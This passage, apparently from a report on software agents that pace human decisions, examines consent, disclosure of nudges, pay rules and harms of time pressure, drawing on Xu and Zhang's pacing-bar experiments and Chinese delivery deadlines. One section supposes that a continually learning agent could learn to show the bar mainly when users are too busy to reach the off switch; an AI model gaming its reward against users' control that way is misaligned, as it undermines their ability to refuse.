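Xu and Zhang took the standard formal steps. Their local ethics board approved the study, and students read and signed a consent form. The experimenter answered all their questions to make sure they understood the form, then explained the procedure and the sums. Two people withdrew from Xu and Zhang's earlier experiment, so participants could evidently leave.

In their published account, Xu and Zhang do not report whether students were told that a program was choosing when to show the bar, or that it had been trained to make people faster. This omission is not evidence that anyone withheld the information, because researchers seldom print their consent forms in full, and the form or the experimenter may have covered both points. Xu and Zhang released their software and data, and they could answer the question by releasing the form too.

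Telling only the adaptive group about the program would have spoiled the comparison, because the groups would have differed in what they knew as well as in the bars they saw. But researchers can tell everyone that for half the participants a program times the bar according to their speed, and for the other half it appears at random. Similarly, in *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) told all participants in an experiment on end-of-life care that there were two versions of a form and which answers came already ticked on each.

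### Would telling people spoil the effect?

Operators may object that a cue stops working once people know what it is for. The philosopher Luc Bovens similarly thought that nudges "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein and colleagues tested this on defaults, the options that take effect unless a person chooses something else.

The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers. (The article gives their number as both 758 and 1,027.) Each filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The form covered five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Some forms had the life-prolonging answers already ticked, and others had the answers favouring comfort ticked. Half the groups learned about the defaults before they began, and half only after finishing. Everyone then filled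 in a second form with nothing ticked.

| Which choice | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolonging default | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, for people told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default still worked after a warning. But its effect appeared to shrink by about two fifths, and of the five treatments, only dialysis showed a remaining effect that was significant on its own. The defaults had no effect on people's overall goal for their care, and more than three quarters chose comfort whichever form they received. One explanation is that people had firm views about the goal and weaker ones about particular treatments. Their views on pace are probably more like their views on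 treatments, since few people have a firm view on how many seconds to spend on a sum.

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would give to a climate protection fund. One group saw an empty box. Four groups saw a button suggesting €8, and three of these also got a message. The first message warned that the suggestion might influence their decision, the second explained that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and the third did both.

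The default raised contributions even when students knew its purpose, or both its purpose and its possible influence. The result was inconclusive for students warned only about its possible influence. The four groups with a default did not differ significantly from one another, but each had only about 43 students. If individual gifts had a standard deviation of €3 (a guess), the difference between any two groups would be uncertain by about €1.30 in either direction, or about half the average gift of €2.63.

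In *'Fear of the Light'?*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues reduced that uncertainty by pooling 114 results from 19 publications, with 20,988 participants in all. On average, disclosing a nudge changed its effectiveness by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.08), which is almost nothing. But the individual results varied widely, so disclosure may strengthen some nudges and weaken others. In one experiment that Michaelsen describes, the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they knew about the default.

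Michaelsen also explains why the average may be too reassuring. If half the participants don't take in a disclosure, it can hardly change what they do. Most of the experiments involved small or imaginary stakes, and in many of them the nudge favoured the researchers, such as by getting people to answer extra questions without pay. Participants then learn from a message explaining the nudge what the researchers want, and those who depend on researchers for paid work may go along with it.

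These findings give only weak support for disclosed timers. Defaults account for 103 of the 114 results that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined. Michaelsen's review covers some other nudges, including messages about what most people do and the placement of healthy food, but no timers. A default also acts once, while a bar can appear hundreds of times, so people have many chances to learn to ignore it.

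The purpose of the nudge matters too. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues expected students to give more when they knew the purpose of the default, because the message would remind them of a good cause. Getting people to answer faster is a much less inspiring purpose, so a notice about a bar would be closer to their warning about influence, which gave the unclear result.

The most relevant evidence is that Xu and Zhang's students raced against the bar even though they knew it was harmless. This suggests that the pressure can remain even after operators disclose that there are no consequences. The evidence doesn't show how much stronger the effect would have been if the students had feared a penalty, or how much weaker if they had known that the program was built to speed them up.

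An experiment could test this by giving one group the full notice and another a minimal one, then checking what each group understood. If the full notice halved the 5.3% speedup, and people varied as much as in Xu and Zhang's adaptive group, researchers would need a little over 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

Even if telling people about a cue stopped it from working, that would be a poor reason to keep it secret. If a cue works only on people who don't know its purpose, none of the people it works on have agreed to that purpose. An operator who expects users to resist the cue once they understand it has good reason to think they would refuse it. If the cue still works after disclosure, the operator loses nothing by being open.

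People may still respond to an influence they know about without accepting it. The students who raced a bar they knew was empty may have approved of it, or they may have been unable to ignore it. Knowing about a pressure doesn't give people control over it, so they need a way to stop the bar as well as a description of it.

### Explaining afterwards

Some experiments can't work if participants know everything in advance. The Belmont commission accepted incomplete disclosure only if it was truly necessary for the research, hid no risk that was more than minimal, and came with an adequate plan to tell participants afterwards, where appropriate, what the researchers had left out. The commission also ruled out hiding risks to get people to take part. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists who deceive participants to explain the deception as early as feasible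 and let them withdraw their data.

Researchers studying a bar could reasonably keep quiet about which questions will have it, since surprise may be part of what they are testing. But telling people that the bar appears at random when a program chooses where it appears would be deception, which needs a stronger justification. Given the evidence on disclosed nudges, researchers can't assume that secrecy is necessary. They can also ask people at the start to agree that some details will be withheld until the end, so that participants at least know something is missing. US research regulations recognise such agreements for some brief and harmless studies.

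A useful debriefing would be tailored to each student. The experimenter could show them when the bar appeared, what the program was rewarded for, and how their speed and errors changed. The experimenter could then offer to delete their data.

But debriefing doesn't undo an influence. In Loewenstein and colleagues' study, participants learned about the default after the first form, then answered again on a blank one, and 11 points of the default's original 17-point effect remained. The researchers suggest that people may have found reasons for their first answers, wanted to be consistent, or not bothered to think again. Pace can also persist, because people in Swaroop and colleagues' early experiment stayed fast after the timers disappeared.

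For practice sums, deleting the data is close to a full remedy, because nothing else depends on the answers. Someone who has signed a loan agreement under a countdown needs the chance to cancel it and decide again without one. Late disclosure can also lose the operator goodwill. Michaelsen cites two experiments in which people who found out afterwards that they had been nudged thought worse of whoever had done it, while other experiments found no such effect when people were told beforehand.

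A company can't justify hiding how its timer works by citing the rules for research. Those rules allow some secrecy because a study aims at general knowledge, has independent reviewers and comes to an end. A commercial pacing system may have none of these features.

### Consent at school and at work

A volunteer can usually leave an experiment without losing much, but a student whose teacher assigns the practice website may not feel free to stop using it. The American Psychological Association's code addresses a similar problem in research by requiring psychologists who offer course credit for taking part to give students an equitable alternative. A school could likewise offer the same exercises without the bar, for the same marks, and keep teachers from seeing which version each student chose.

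Employees have more to lose, and hiding their choice may not protect them. Suppose an insurance reviewer finishes 40 cases a day without the bar and about 42 with it, a 5% gain. Her manager sees most of the team reach 42 and makes that the target. She can still turn the bar off, but she will then miss the target every day, so her consent is no longer voluntary.

When workers can't realistically refuse, their employer shouldn't use consent to justify the pacing. The employer has to show that the pacing would be fair even to someone who would have said no, for example because it demonstrably prevents errors and burdens workers little. The employer should still tell workers everything in the notice, because they can use the information to complain, bargain or recognize when the system is affecting their judgment.

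### Consent to software that keeps changing

Xu and Zhang stopped training their agent before students interacted with it, so a description given at the start would have stayed accurate throughout the session. They suggest tuning the agent to each user or moving it to other tasks, either of which would change what people had agreed to.

Suppose a worker accepts a bar that appears on about half her cases. Six months later, the program has learned to show it on nine cases in ten during the last hour of the day, when she is tired and responds to it most. She never agreed to anything like this, even though nobody has changed the program's goal or code and every sentence in the original notice is still true.

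Asking for consent after every update would be tiresome, and people would soon click without reading. A better approach is to ask for consent to a range of changes. The operator could promise that the bar will never appear on more than half of cases in any hour, that the program will use only response times and that its goal will stay the same. The program could then learn within those limits without asking again. A new goal, a new source of data such as a camera, a new kind of task or a higher limit would require new consent. So would new evidence of harm, because people agreed based on what the operator knew at the time.

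The operator should ask for that decision while the pacing is off. The Belmont commission warned that presenting information too fast, with too little time to consider it, can undermine an informed choice. If the five-second bar ran above the sample notice, it would fill about six times before an average reader finished. Someone who clicked "Agree" just to stop the bar would have consented under the pressure the notice was supposed to explain. Asking in the middle of a timed task creates the same problem, even if the notice itself has no timer, because reading it leaves less time for the task.

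### An off switch as continuing consent

A switch that stays on the screen lets someone change her mind after she has signed the consent form and learned how the bar feels and whether it helps. In *Self++* (2026), Piumsomboon proposes a similar principle for AI assistants in virtual and augmented reality. The assistant may adjust its support over time, but its intent and limits should stay clear to the user, who should keep the right to endorse, contest and override what it does. This is a design framework rather than a tested result, but it fits pacing well because a person's need for help with pace can change within minutes.

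The switch that turns off the pacing bar should be easy to reach and work at once, and people shouldn't have to give a reason for using it. It should also stop the program from collecting response times for pacing, or a second switch should do that. Slower settings are useful too, since someone may want a bar during routine sums and none during hard ones. In an experiment, researchers can analyze people who turn the bar off as part of their original groups, and report how many did so and when.

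Even if people can switch pacing off, the operator should still ask them at the start whether they want it. A bar that starts switched on will stay on for many people who would never have chosen it, so an untouched switch doesn't prove consent. Loewenstein and colleagues' second form shows that an earlier default can influence people even when they have to answer afresh. Pacing should therefore start switched off, and the operator should ask again from time to time, with neither answer selected in advance.

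Protective delays are a partial exception. If customers could instantly switch off a bank's wait before large transfers, a fraudster could hurry them into doing so. The bank could instead let customers switch it off with effect from the next day. They would still control the rule, but they would have to change it at a calmer moment.

A program that keeps learning could also affect whether people use the switch. Xu and Zhang's agent earned its reward from the seconds it saved. If a similar agent kept learning from real users, it would earn little after someone turned the bar off, so training would favour schedules that kept the bar on. The agent might become gentler, which would be welcome, but it might also learn to show the bar mainly when people were too busy to reach for the switch. The operator can reduce this incentive by excluding everything after a switch-off from training and crediting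 the agent with its average reward for those questions, so that it neither gains nor loses when someone opts out.

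## How do pay and the instruction to put accuracy first change the case?

Someone who has agreed to a pacing bar still decides how closely to follow it, and money affects that decision. Xu and Zhang told students to put accuracy first and paid them accordingly, which gave them a good reason to resist being hurried. Many online workers have the opposite incentive, because they earn a fixed sum per item and being careful costs them money.

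### The payment rules

In their later experiment, Xu and Zhang told the eighty students that they would rank them by average accuracy and use average response time to break ties. Rank determined the starting payment.

| Rank | Payment before deductions |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | $70 |
| 4–9 | $50 |
| 10–15 | $35 |
| 16–30 | $30 |
| Everyone else | $20 |

Each wrong answer then cost $1, but nobody received less than $10. The visit took 20 to 30 minutes, so even the minimum was at least $20 an hour. The earlier experiment paid between $10 and $100 under a rule that also put accuracy before speed. It took about an hour a day for two days, so the minimum was roughly $5 an hour.

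Ten errors in 200 questions, or 95% accuracy, would reduce a $20 payment to the $10 floor. Further errors would cost nothing, so the deductions would stop discouraging mistakes among the students who make the most errors. But students got no feedback on their answers during the test sessions, so they could not have known exactly how many errors they had made.

### A second saved and a dollar lost

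The adaptive bar saved students about 30 seconds per 100 questions. If a student values her time at $15 an hour, those 30 seconds are worth about 12 cents. One extra error costs her a dollar, so she gains only if the bar causes fewer than about one extra error per 800 questions.

The drift-diffusion model suggests that deciding faster could easily lose a person more money than the saved time is worth. In the earlier worked example, a careful person who decides 5% faster purely by settling for less evidence loses about half a percentage point of accuracy. Over 100 questions that costs her 50 cents, about four times the value of the time she saves.

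Speed could also earn students money by breaking ties in accuracy. Ties were probably common, because each of the 200 questions was worth only half a percentage point. If most of the eighty students scored between 90% and 100%, they shared only 21 possible scores, or about four students per score. For two students tied at a prize cutoff, being slightly faster was worth between $5 and $20. But one more error would cost a student a dollar and put her behind everyone she had been tied with, so the rules still favored accuracy whenever it conflicted with speed.

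The agent had no such reason to avoid errors, because its reward was one point for each second saved. At $15 an hour, a $1 error cancels out 240 saved seconds, so a reward that matched the student's interests would have subtracted 240 points per error. Suppose that over 100 questions the bar saved a student 30 seconds and caused one extra error, an effect the experiment was too small to rule out. The agent would have earned 30 points, while the student would have been 88 cents worse off.

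The researchers would have kept the dollar she lost. Nothing suggests they wanted students to make mistakes, but a company using the same rules would save money each time its software hurried someone into an error.

### A safeguard that is also a confound

Xu and Zhang attribute their null result on accuracy to the instruction to put accuracy first, and the payment rules make that explanation more plausible. Students who expect to pay for mistakes may read and click faster because of a bar without cutting short their thinking.

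If so, the agent was safe to use only because the instruction and the payment rules led the students to resist being sped up. An office that installs the same agent would lack this protection unless it also pays people to be accurate. The null result on accuracy therefore does not carry over to places with different pay, even if a larger experiment confirmed it.

The speedup also may not carry over to people who earn more by working faster. Speed earned the students almost nothing except in ties, so they had time to spare. People paid for speed have probably cut much of that spare time already, and a bar might make them only a little faster unless they also became careless.

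Neither experiment can show how much the pay and instruction mattered, because all participants worked under the same rules. Researchers could find out with four groups. Two groups, one with the bar and one without, would receive the accuracy-first instruction and pay. Another such pair would receive a neutral instruction and flat pay. If the bar lowered accuracy only in the second pair, that would mean the accuracy-first rules had protected accuracy in the first. The study would have to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. Separating the effect of the instruction from that of the pay would take still more groups.

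Few researchers in this field look closely at pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of online workers making decisions with AI. Bonuses came up in 52 of them, but only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and only five discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants. Eight did not mention incentives. By that standard, Xu and Zhang's account of their later experiment is unusually complete.

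### Does paying for accuracy make people accurate?

Paying for accuracy works best when effort can improve the answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research on this. Ho and colleagues found that performance pay raised the quality of online work only on tasks where effort helps. In an experiment by Stone and Ziebart, people paid for performance took longer, examined more information and chose more accurately than people rewarded at random. Effort helps with sums, since anyone who can do them can also check them, so accuracy pay had a good chance of working on Xu and Zhang's students.

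Spotting fake hotel reviews responds much less. People get about 55% right, hardly better than guessing. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 people 24 reviews to judge. Participants made a first decision, saw an AI's advice, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Everyone worked under three payment rules, with eight reviews for each:

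- 50 cents for a correct answer;
- 50 cents for a correct answer and a loss of 80 cents for a wrong one;
- 50 cents for a correct answer within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen.

When mistakes cost money, people took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer over the advice. This supports the idea that Xu and Zhang's rules slowed people down. But accuracy barely changed, because people had no reliable way of using the extra time.

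With the 30-second limit, people hurried more than they needed to, averaging about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 under the other two rules. Accuracy fell slightly, and people became worse at telling good advice from bad, most clearly when the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. One participant described "relying on the AI's decision" in the timed cases and looking for typos in the others.

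A wrong answer earned nothing under this rule too, so paying for accuracy did not fully protect people from the effects of time pressure. But this limit was a real deadline, whereas Xu and Zhang's students could ignore the bar without penalty.

### Who pays for care under piece rates

Suppose a worker labels images for 2 cents each and spends six seconds on each one, so she earns $12 an hour. Her employer then tells her to put accuracy first, and she slows to eight seconds. Her earnings fall by $3 to $9 an hour, while the employer still pays 2 cents per image.

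Piece workers also do unpaid work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on the people who label data for AI, cites a report that online workers did 18 minutes of unpaid work, such as looking for tasks, for each hour of paid work. The table applies that figure to the same job.

| Seconds per image | Hourly pay at 2 cents an image | Hourly pay including unpaid time | Piece rate needed for $12 per paid hour |
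|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 (5% faster) | $12.63 | $9.72 | 1.9 cents |
| 6 | $12.00 | $9.23 | 2 cents |
| 8 | $9.00 | $6.92 | 2.7 cents |
| 16 (six, plus a ten-second forced delay) | $4.50 | $3.46 | 5.3 cents |

Once unpaid time is included, taking two more seconds per image lowers her pay below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. An unpaid ten-second delay before each answer would be far worse for her, even if it were meant to help her answer correctly.

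Checking her work may not raise her income even if the employer pays only for correct answers. Spending eight seconds on each image instead of six takes a third longer, so she earns more per hour only if the share of her answers that are accepted rises by more than a third. If that share rose from 80% to 100%, she would still earn $9.00 an hour instead of $9.60.

A bar that made her 5% faster would add 63 cents an hour to her pay as long as the employer accepted the work. Unlike Xu and Zhang's students, she has the same goal as an agent designed to speed up decisions. The extra mistakes would harm whoever relies on the labels, and that person has no say in the pace.

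Workers on these platforms have actually earned less than in this example. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) recorded how 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, spent their time over a week. A third of that time was unpaid, and counting it reduced the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) put the median at $1.77 an hour, or $3.18 without the unpaid time. The unpaid time in that analysis consisted of searching for tasks, working on tasks that employers later rejected and starting tasks that workers never submitted.

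Toxtli and colleagues found that the largest category of unpaid work they measured was work on tasks that timed out, which took up a median of 4.5 minutes of a worker's day. A task timer is a real deadline for these workers, because if they are careful on a long task, they risk losing all the pay for it. A worker who has lost pay this way has good reason to hurry whenever a timer appears.

### Why piece pay encourages people to accept AI advice

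Piece pay also makes it costly to check an AI's suggestion. In Holstein and colleagues' model, a person who cares only about money and effort accepts the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort cost / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose the worker who earns 2 cents is now paid only for correct answers, and that she would be right 95% of the time if she worked the answer out herself, which takes two seconds longer than accepting the AI's. At $12 an hour, those two seconds are worth two thirds of a cent, or 0.33 of her pay for a correct answer. Subtracting 0.33 from 0.95 gives 0.62, so she does better by accepting the AI's answer even if it is right only 62% of the time, and her overreliance is a sensible response to her pay. If each wrong answer also cost her a dollar, as it cost Xu and Zhang's students, the 0.33 would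 shrink to less than 0.01, and she would accept the AI's answer only if it were about as accurate as she was.

Holstein and colleagues suggest a bonus for people who work out the right answer themselves. They tested it on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen it themselves. The third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

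| Bonus for choosing the answer oneself | Photographs finished | Accuracy | AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 64.3% | 51% |
| On every photograph | 26.9 | 63.2% | 13% |
| Only where the AI had low confidence | 23.6 | 65.3% | 20% |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer outright, but the evidence that they changed accuracy is weak. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but they put its size at 0.09 standard deviations. Chance would often produce a difference that small in an ordinary comparison between two groups of sixty. The targeted bonus also made the work more mentally demanding. People offered it finished fewer photographs, so they got about 15 right in the five minutes, compared with about 16 without a bonus.

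The bonus also encouraged people to decline the AI's answer and then enter the same one themselves. They did this in 45% of responses when the bonus applied to every photograph, compared with 17% when there was no bonus. Some of this was honest agreement, but participants admitted doing it for the money. Holstein and colleagues conclude that employers should pay workers adequately for the extra mental effort and involve them in designing such schemes.

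### Can the pay be too generous?

Payment can also undermine the consent an operator relies on. The Belmont Report warns against undue influence, in which researchers offer an excessive or improper reward to get people to take part. It adds that an ordinary payment can become undue when the recipient is especially vulnerable. Money may lead people to accept a risk they would otherwise have good reason to refuse.

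A prize of $70 for half an hour is a lot of money to most students, but the main known risk was a short spell of anxiety. Generous pay is not a problem when the task is nearly harmless. The same prize would be more troubling if Xu and Zhang had recruited people with anxiety disorders, or if the sessions had lasted for weeks.

A student who finds the bar distressing halfway through may stay because she still hopes to win a prize. Xu and Zhang do not report what they would have paid someone who left early. Paying people who leave early for their time, at the same hourly rate as the minimum payment, would make it easier to stop. Ranking people by speed, even just to break ties, would also discourage them from using an off switch, because anyone who turned the bar off might fall behind those who left it on.

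### Fairer ways to pay

Under hourly pay, the operator rather than the worker pays for the extra time that careful work takes. At $12 an hour, an image that takes eight seconds costs the operator 2.7 cents, compared with 2 cents for one that takes six, and the operator has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth it. But hourly pay does not reward accuracy by itself, and an operator can restore the pressure to work fast by setting a quota.

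An hourly minimum with bonuses on top avoids some of these problems. Haduong and Smith guaranteed at least $20 an hour and made up the difference for anyone whose bonuses fell short. The guarantee was necessary because, when wrong answers cost 80 cents, a person had to be right 62% of the time to break even. Someone with the usual accuracy of 55% would have lost about 8 cents per review. A guarantee weakens the penalty for anyone near the minimum, as Xu and Zhang's $10 floor did, but this is a reasonable tradeoff for making sure that nobody works for almost nothing.

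The simplest remedy for forced delays is to pay people for the wait. Ten seconds at $12 an hour costs 3.3 cents, more than the price of labeling one image in the example. An operator who doesn't have to pay can impose delays everywhere, but one who does will want evidence that the delay prevents mistakes and will probably reserve it for the cases where it does.

International labor standards do not yet settle who should pay for the time workers spend waiting. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted its first treaty on platform work, including online tasks such as data labeling. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty requires clear information about pay and deductions. OnLabor's *Making Gig Work Pay* notes that the treaty does not directly address waiting time, but argues that older conventions already do, because they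 count time spent at an employer's disposal as working time. A worker waiting for a greyed-out button to become active is likewise at the operator's disposal.

Deductions for errors are harder to fix. It seems unfair to hurry someone and then deduct money for the resulting mistakes, but if an operator waived the deduction whenever a cue was on the screen, people would soon learn that they could be careless when it appeared. It is better to treat all questions alike and pay for accuracy as a bonus. For students outside the top thirty, Xu and Zhang could have offered $10 plus a $10 bonus that shrank by $1 with each error. The payments would have been identical, but the students would not have felt they were losing money they already had. Haduong and Smith cite research in which people felt more pressure from a possible loss than from an equivalent gain.

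Prizes raise a separate problem because one person's cues can affect another person's pay. Xu and Zhang do not say whether the adaptive and random groups competed for the same prizes. If they did, 30 of the 80 students could win more than $20, and the adaptive group had an advantage in ties because its bar made people faster. If each group had its own full set of prizes, 30 of the 40 students in each could win more than $20, and nobody lost out because of the other group's bar. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving each group an equal set of prizes and leaving speed out of the ranking.

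Some of these changes would weaken the fear of losing money, which may have kept students accurate. A worker on a secure hourly wage with no deductions loses less by giving in to a bar than Xu and Zhang's students did. An operator who adopts fairer pay therefore has to measure errors again under the new rules, and should reward the agent for accuracy instead of relying on that fear.

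## Who can be harmed when software sets the pace?

An operator who carefully measures errors can still miss other harms. A cue can distress people without changing their answers, or help most users while making a few worse off. A reasonable time limit can shrink as people learn to meet it. Operators can also use a pacing tool for a purpose its users never expected, and a wait meant to protect people can delay something urgent. Most of the evidence for these harms comes from studies of ordinary time pressure, because few researchers have tested trained agents that hurry people.

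### Stress and habit

Xu and Zhang's students said the bar made them feel more stressed, but their sessions were short. *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, a systematic review of research on people who work against a clock every day, lists time pressure, overwork, unstable income and unfair customer ratings among the causes of substantial distress. The same workers often face all of these, so it is hard to tell how much of the distress comes from time pressure.

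Time pressure may also change which mistakes people make. People tend to act when they might win something and freeze when they might lose something. This tendency, called Pavlovian bias, misleads them when the right move is the opposite, such as pressing a button to avoid a loss. In *Time Pressure Increases Reliance on Pavlovian Bias during Decision-Making*, Sharma and Seger (2026) tested 98 people on a task in which they had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. They found that people relied on the bias more when they had less time, and that people with more time learned which responses worked. The study is a conference poster whose abstract gives no effect sizes, so its evidence is tentative.

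The drift-diffusion model offers one reason to expect such a result. A habit can be represented as a head start, so that the tally begins at a point z instead of at zero. If z is positive when the habit favors the correct answer and negative when it favors the wrong one, then

accuracy = (1 − exp(−2v(a + z)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va/s²))

With drift and noise both at 1, as in the earlier example, a head start of 0.3 gives these figures.

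| Threshold | Accuracy when the habit is right | Accuracy when the habit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 98% | 91% |
| 1 | 94% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 38% |

A careful person usually collects enough evidence to overcome a misleading habit. A hasty person does nearly as well when the habit is right, but gets most of the exceptions wrong. If the habit is right in nine cases out of ten, the hasty person is still right 87% of the time, which might satisfy an operator who looks only at the average.

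The operator should check accuracy separately on cases where the usual answer is wrong, such as the rare fraudulent claim among hundreds of honest ones. A quicker check is to see whether people choose the usual answer more often after the operator switches on a timer, which doesn't require knowing which answers were correct. Neither check detects stress, so the operator also has to ask people how they feel and notice when they turn the pacing cues off.

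### Averages that hide losses

Students in Xu and Zhang's adaptive group sped up by 5.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the students were slower with the bar than without it. Some of the spread is chance variation between sessions, so the bar itself may have slowed fewer of them. The students were also young, so their results are a poor guide to how older people would react.

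A uniform time limit is harder on anyone who needs longer to read a question or press a button. Suppose the limit is five seconds. One person spends one second reading and pressing the button, while another, who has a tremor, spends three. Cutting the limit to four seconds takes away a quarter of the first person's thinking time and half of the second person's.

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, required riders chosen at random to stop and photograph themselves in uniform within five minutes. In February 2020 a rider with cerebral palsy missed the deadline on a rainy day, and Meituan shut down the rider's account. It restored the account after a video of the incident spread online. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported this in an investigation that Chuang (2020) translated into English.

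It is harder to predict who will suffer from a visible clock. De Mooij, Kirkham and colleagues gave 39 children aged 8 to 11 simple sums with six possible answers and a limit of eight seconds (*Should online maths learning environments be tailored to individuals' cognitive profiles?*, 2019). About half the children saw a row of coins that lost one coin every second. The others had the same limit but no coins.

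The children gained one point for each second left on the clock if they answered correctly, lost the same number if they were wrong, and scored zero if time ran out. For example, a correct answer after three seconds earned 5 points and a wrong one lost 5. A child who guessed at random after one second would lose 4.7 points on average. Unlike the reward for Xu and Zhang's agent, this rule encourages speed without encouraging guesses.

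On average, the coins made no detectable difference. Children who saw them got 81% of the sums right, compared with 83% for the others. But the groups differed in how strongly scores were related to inhibitory control, the ability to ignore distractions and hold back a tempting wrong response (p = 0.015). Among children who didn't see the coins, those with better control scored higher, while there was no clear relationship among those who did. De Mooij and colleagues suggest that a visible countdown helps children with weak control because they no longer have to track the time themselves. The timer may therefore help the distractible children whom a teacher might want to protect from it.

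Working memory is no better as a guide to who can be harmed. Children with more of it scored higher whether or not they saw the coins. De Mooij and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people with high working memory suffered more under pressure than people with low working memory. An operator who hid the timer only from people with poor working memory could protect the wrong group.

These results are too uncertain to use for assigning timers to children. With 39 participants, the study could reliably detect only large effects. The coins also showed how many points were at stake, so they may have reminded the children of the reward. Because everyone had the same eight-second limit, the experiment could not show whether children would do better with no limit.

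The researchers recruited 42 children but excluded three because distress or tiredness interrupted their sessions. No evidence links these interruptions to the coins. Still, a company that analyzed only completed sessions would miss the people its timer upset most.

Some timed practice seems to help children learn. The Association for Psychological Science's *Science Explains How Children Best Learn Math* describes a review by Nicole McNeil and colleagues, who recommend brief timed sessions to strengthen children's memory of arithmetic facts, paired with reasoning and discussion. That supports a few minutes of quick multiplication practice, but not timing every exercise. Evidence on how time limits affect students who are anxious about maths is sparse, so a school has little basis for assuming that they will be fine.

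An operator can look for unequal effects by examining everyone's results, including those of people who slowed down most, ran out of time or quit. Comparing people who use accessibility settings with everyone else may reveal a problem without requiring anyone to disclose a disability. But averages for small groups are noisy, so a few complaints from screen-reader users may deserve action long before a difference is statistically significant.

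### When yesterday's speed becomes today's limit

A system that learns from compliance can make each faster response the new standard. Suppose a program cuts a 60-minute limit by 5% whenever nearly everyone meets it. After nine cuts the limit is 38 minutes, although no single cut exceeded three minutes. The program's data may also overstate how fast people can safely work. People who can't keep up may quit, leaving only the faster ones in the records, and when someone saves time by breaking a safety rule, the shorter time looks like evidence that the job can be done faster.

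Food delivery platforms in China have cut the time they allow riders for each delivery. A former Meituan station manager told *Renwu* that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. In October 2019, the shortest limit given to a rider for Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, dropped from 32 minutes to 30 for a two-kilometer delivery. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

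According to Chuang's translation, freelance riders lost half their fee if they missed the deadline by even a minute. One Shanghai rider said he rode against the traffic on almost every order, which saved him about five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law. The rider whose limit fell to 30 minutes had obeyed the rules when he was new, but he lost pay for lateness every day and felt incompetent. Later he learned the roads, got used to riding the wrong way and was seldom late.

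If the system learns from trips on which delivery riders break traffic rules, it will underestimate how long a legal trip takes. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls this rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm", and *Renwu* concluded that the riders' own data helped push them to go faster. Customers also came to expect faster deliveries. One man in Shanghai used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited for his food. After deliveries settled at about 26 minutes, he found a wait of just over 30 unbearable and called the rider five times.

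It is less clear how much of the tightening was automatic. The station manager remembered Meituan sending three notices for stations to speed up, which suggests that managers made at least some of the decisions. The companies refused to discuss their algorithms with *Renwu*. The case is strong evidence that deadlines tightened and that riders broke traffic laws to meet them, but weaker evidence that learning software alone caused the tightening.

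#### Accidents

In Shanghai in 2017, a serious injury or death involving a delivery driver occurred every 2.5 days, according to a report cited by Sixth Tone. Chengdu's traffic police reported 196 accidents involving riders in 2018, with 155 casualties. These counts don't show how many accidents would have happened with longer deadlines.

*Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a review of public health research, provides a stronger comparison. The arrival of food-delivery platforms in 18 Chinese cities was associated with an average of 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city per year. But the platforms also put far more scooters on the road, which would cause accidents even if nobody were in a hurry.

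*Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* describes a plausible link between deadlines and accidents: riders may speed, cut across traffic or ride against it when a traffic jam makes a strict deadline hard to meet. The review of gig delivery workers mentioned earlier found that an average of 25% had had road accidents, but the underlying studies varied so much that this average is a poor guide to the rate in any one city or on any one platform.

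#### What the platforms changed

The platforms responded quickly to the *Renwu* article in September 2020. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility and promised longer limits in bad weather. The South China Morning Post reported that Ele.me announced a button that let customers agree to wait up to ten minutes longer. Critics objected that this shifted responsibility to customers.

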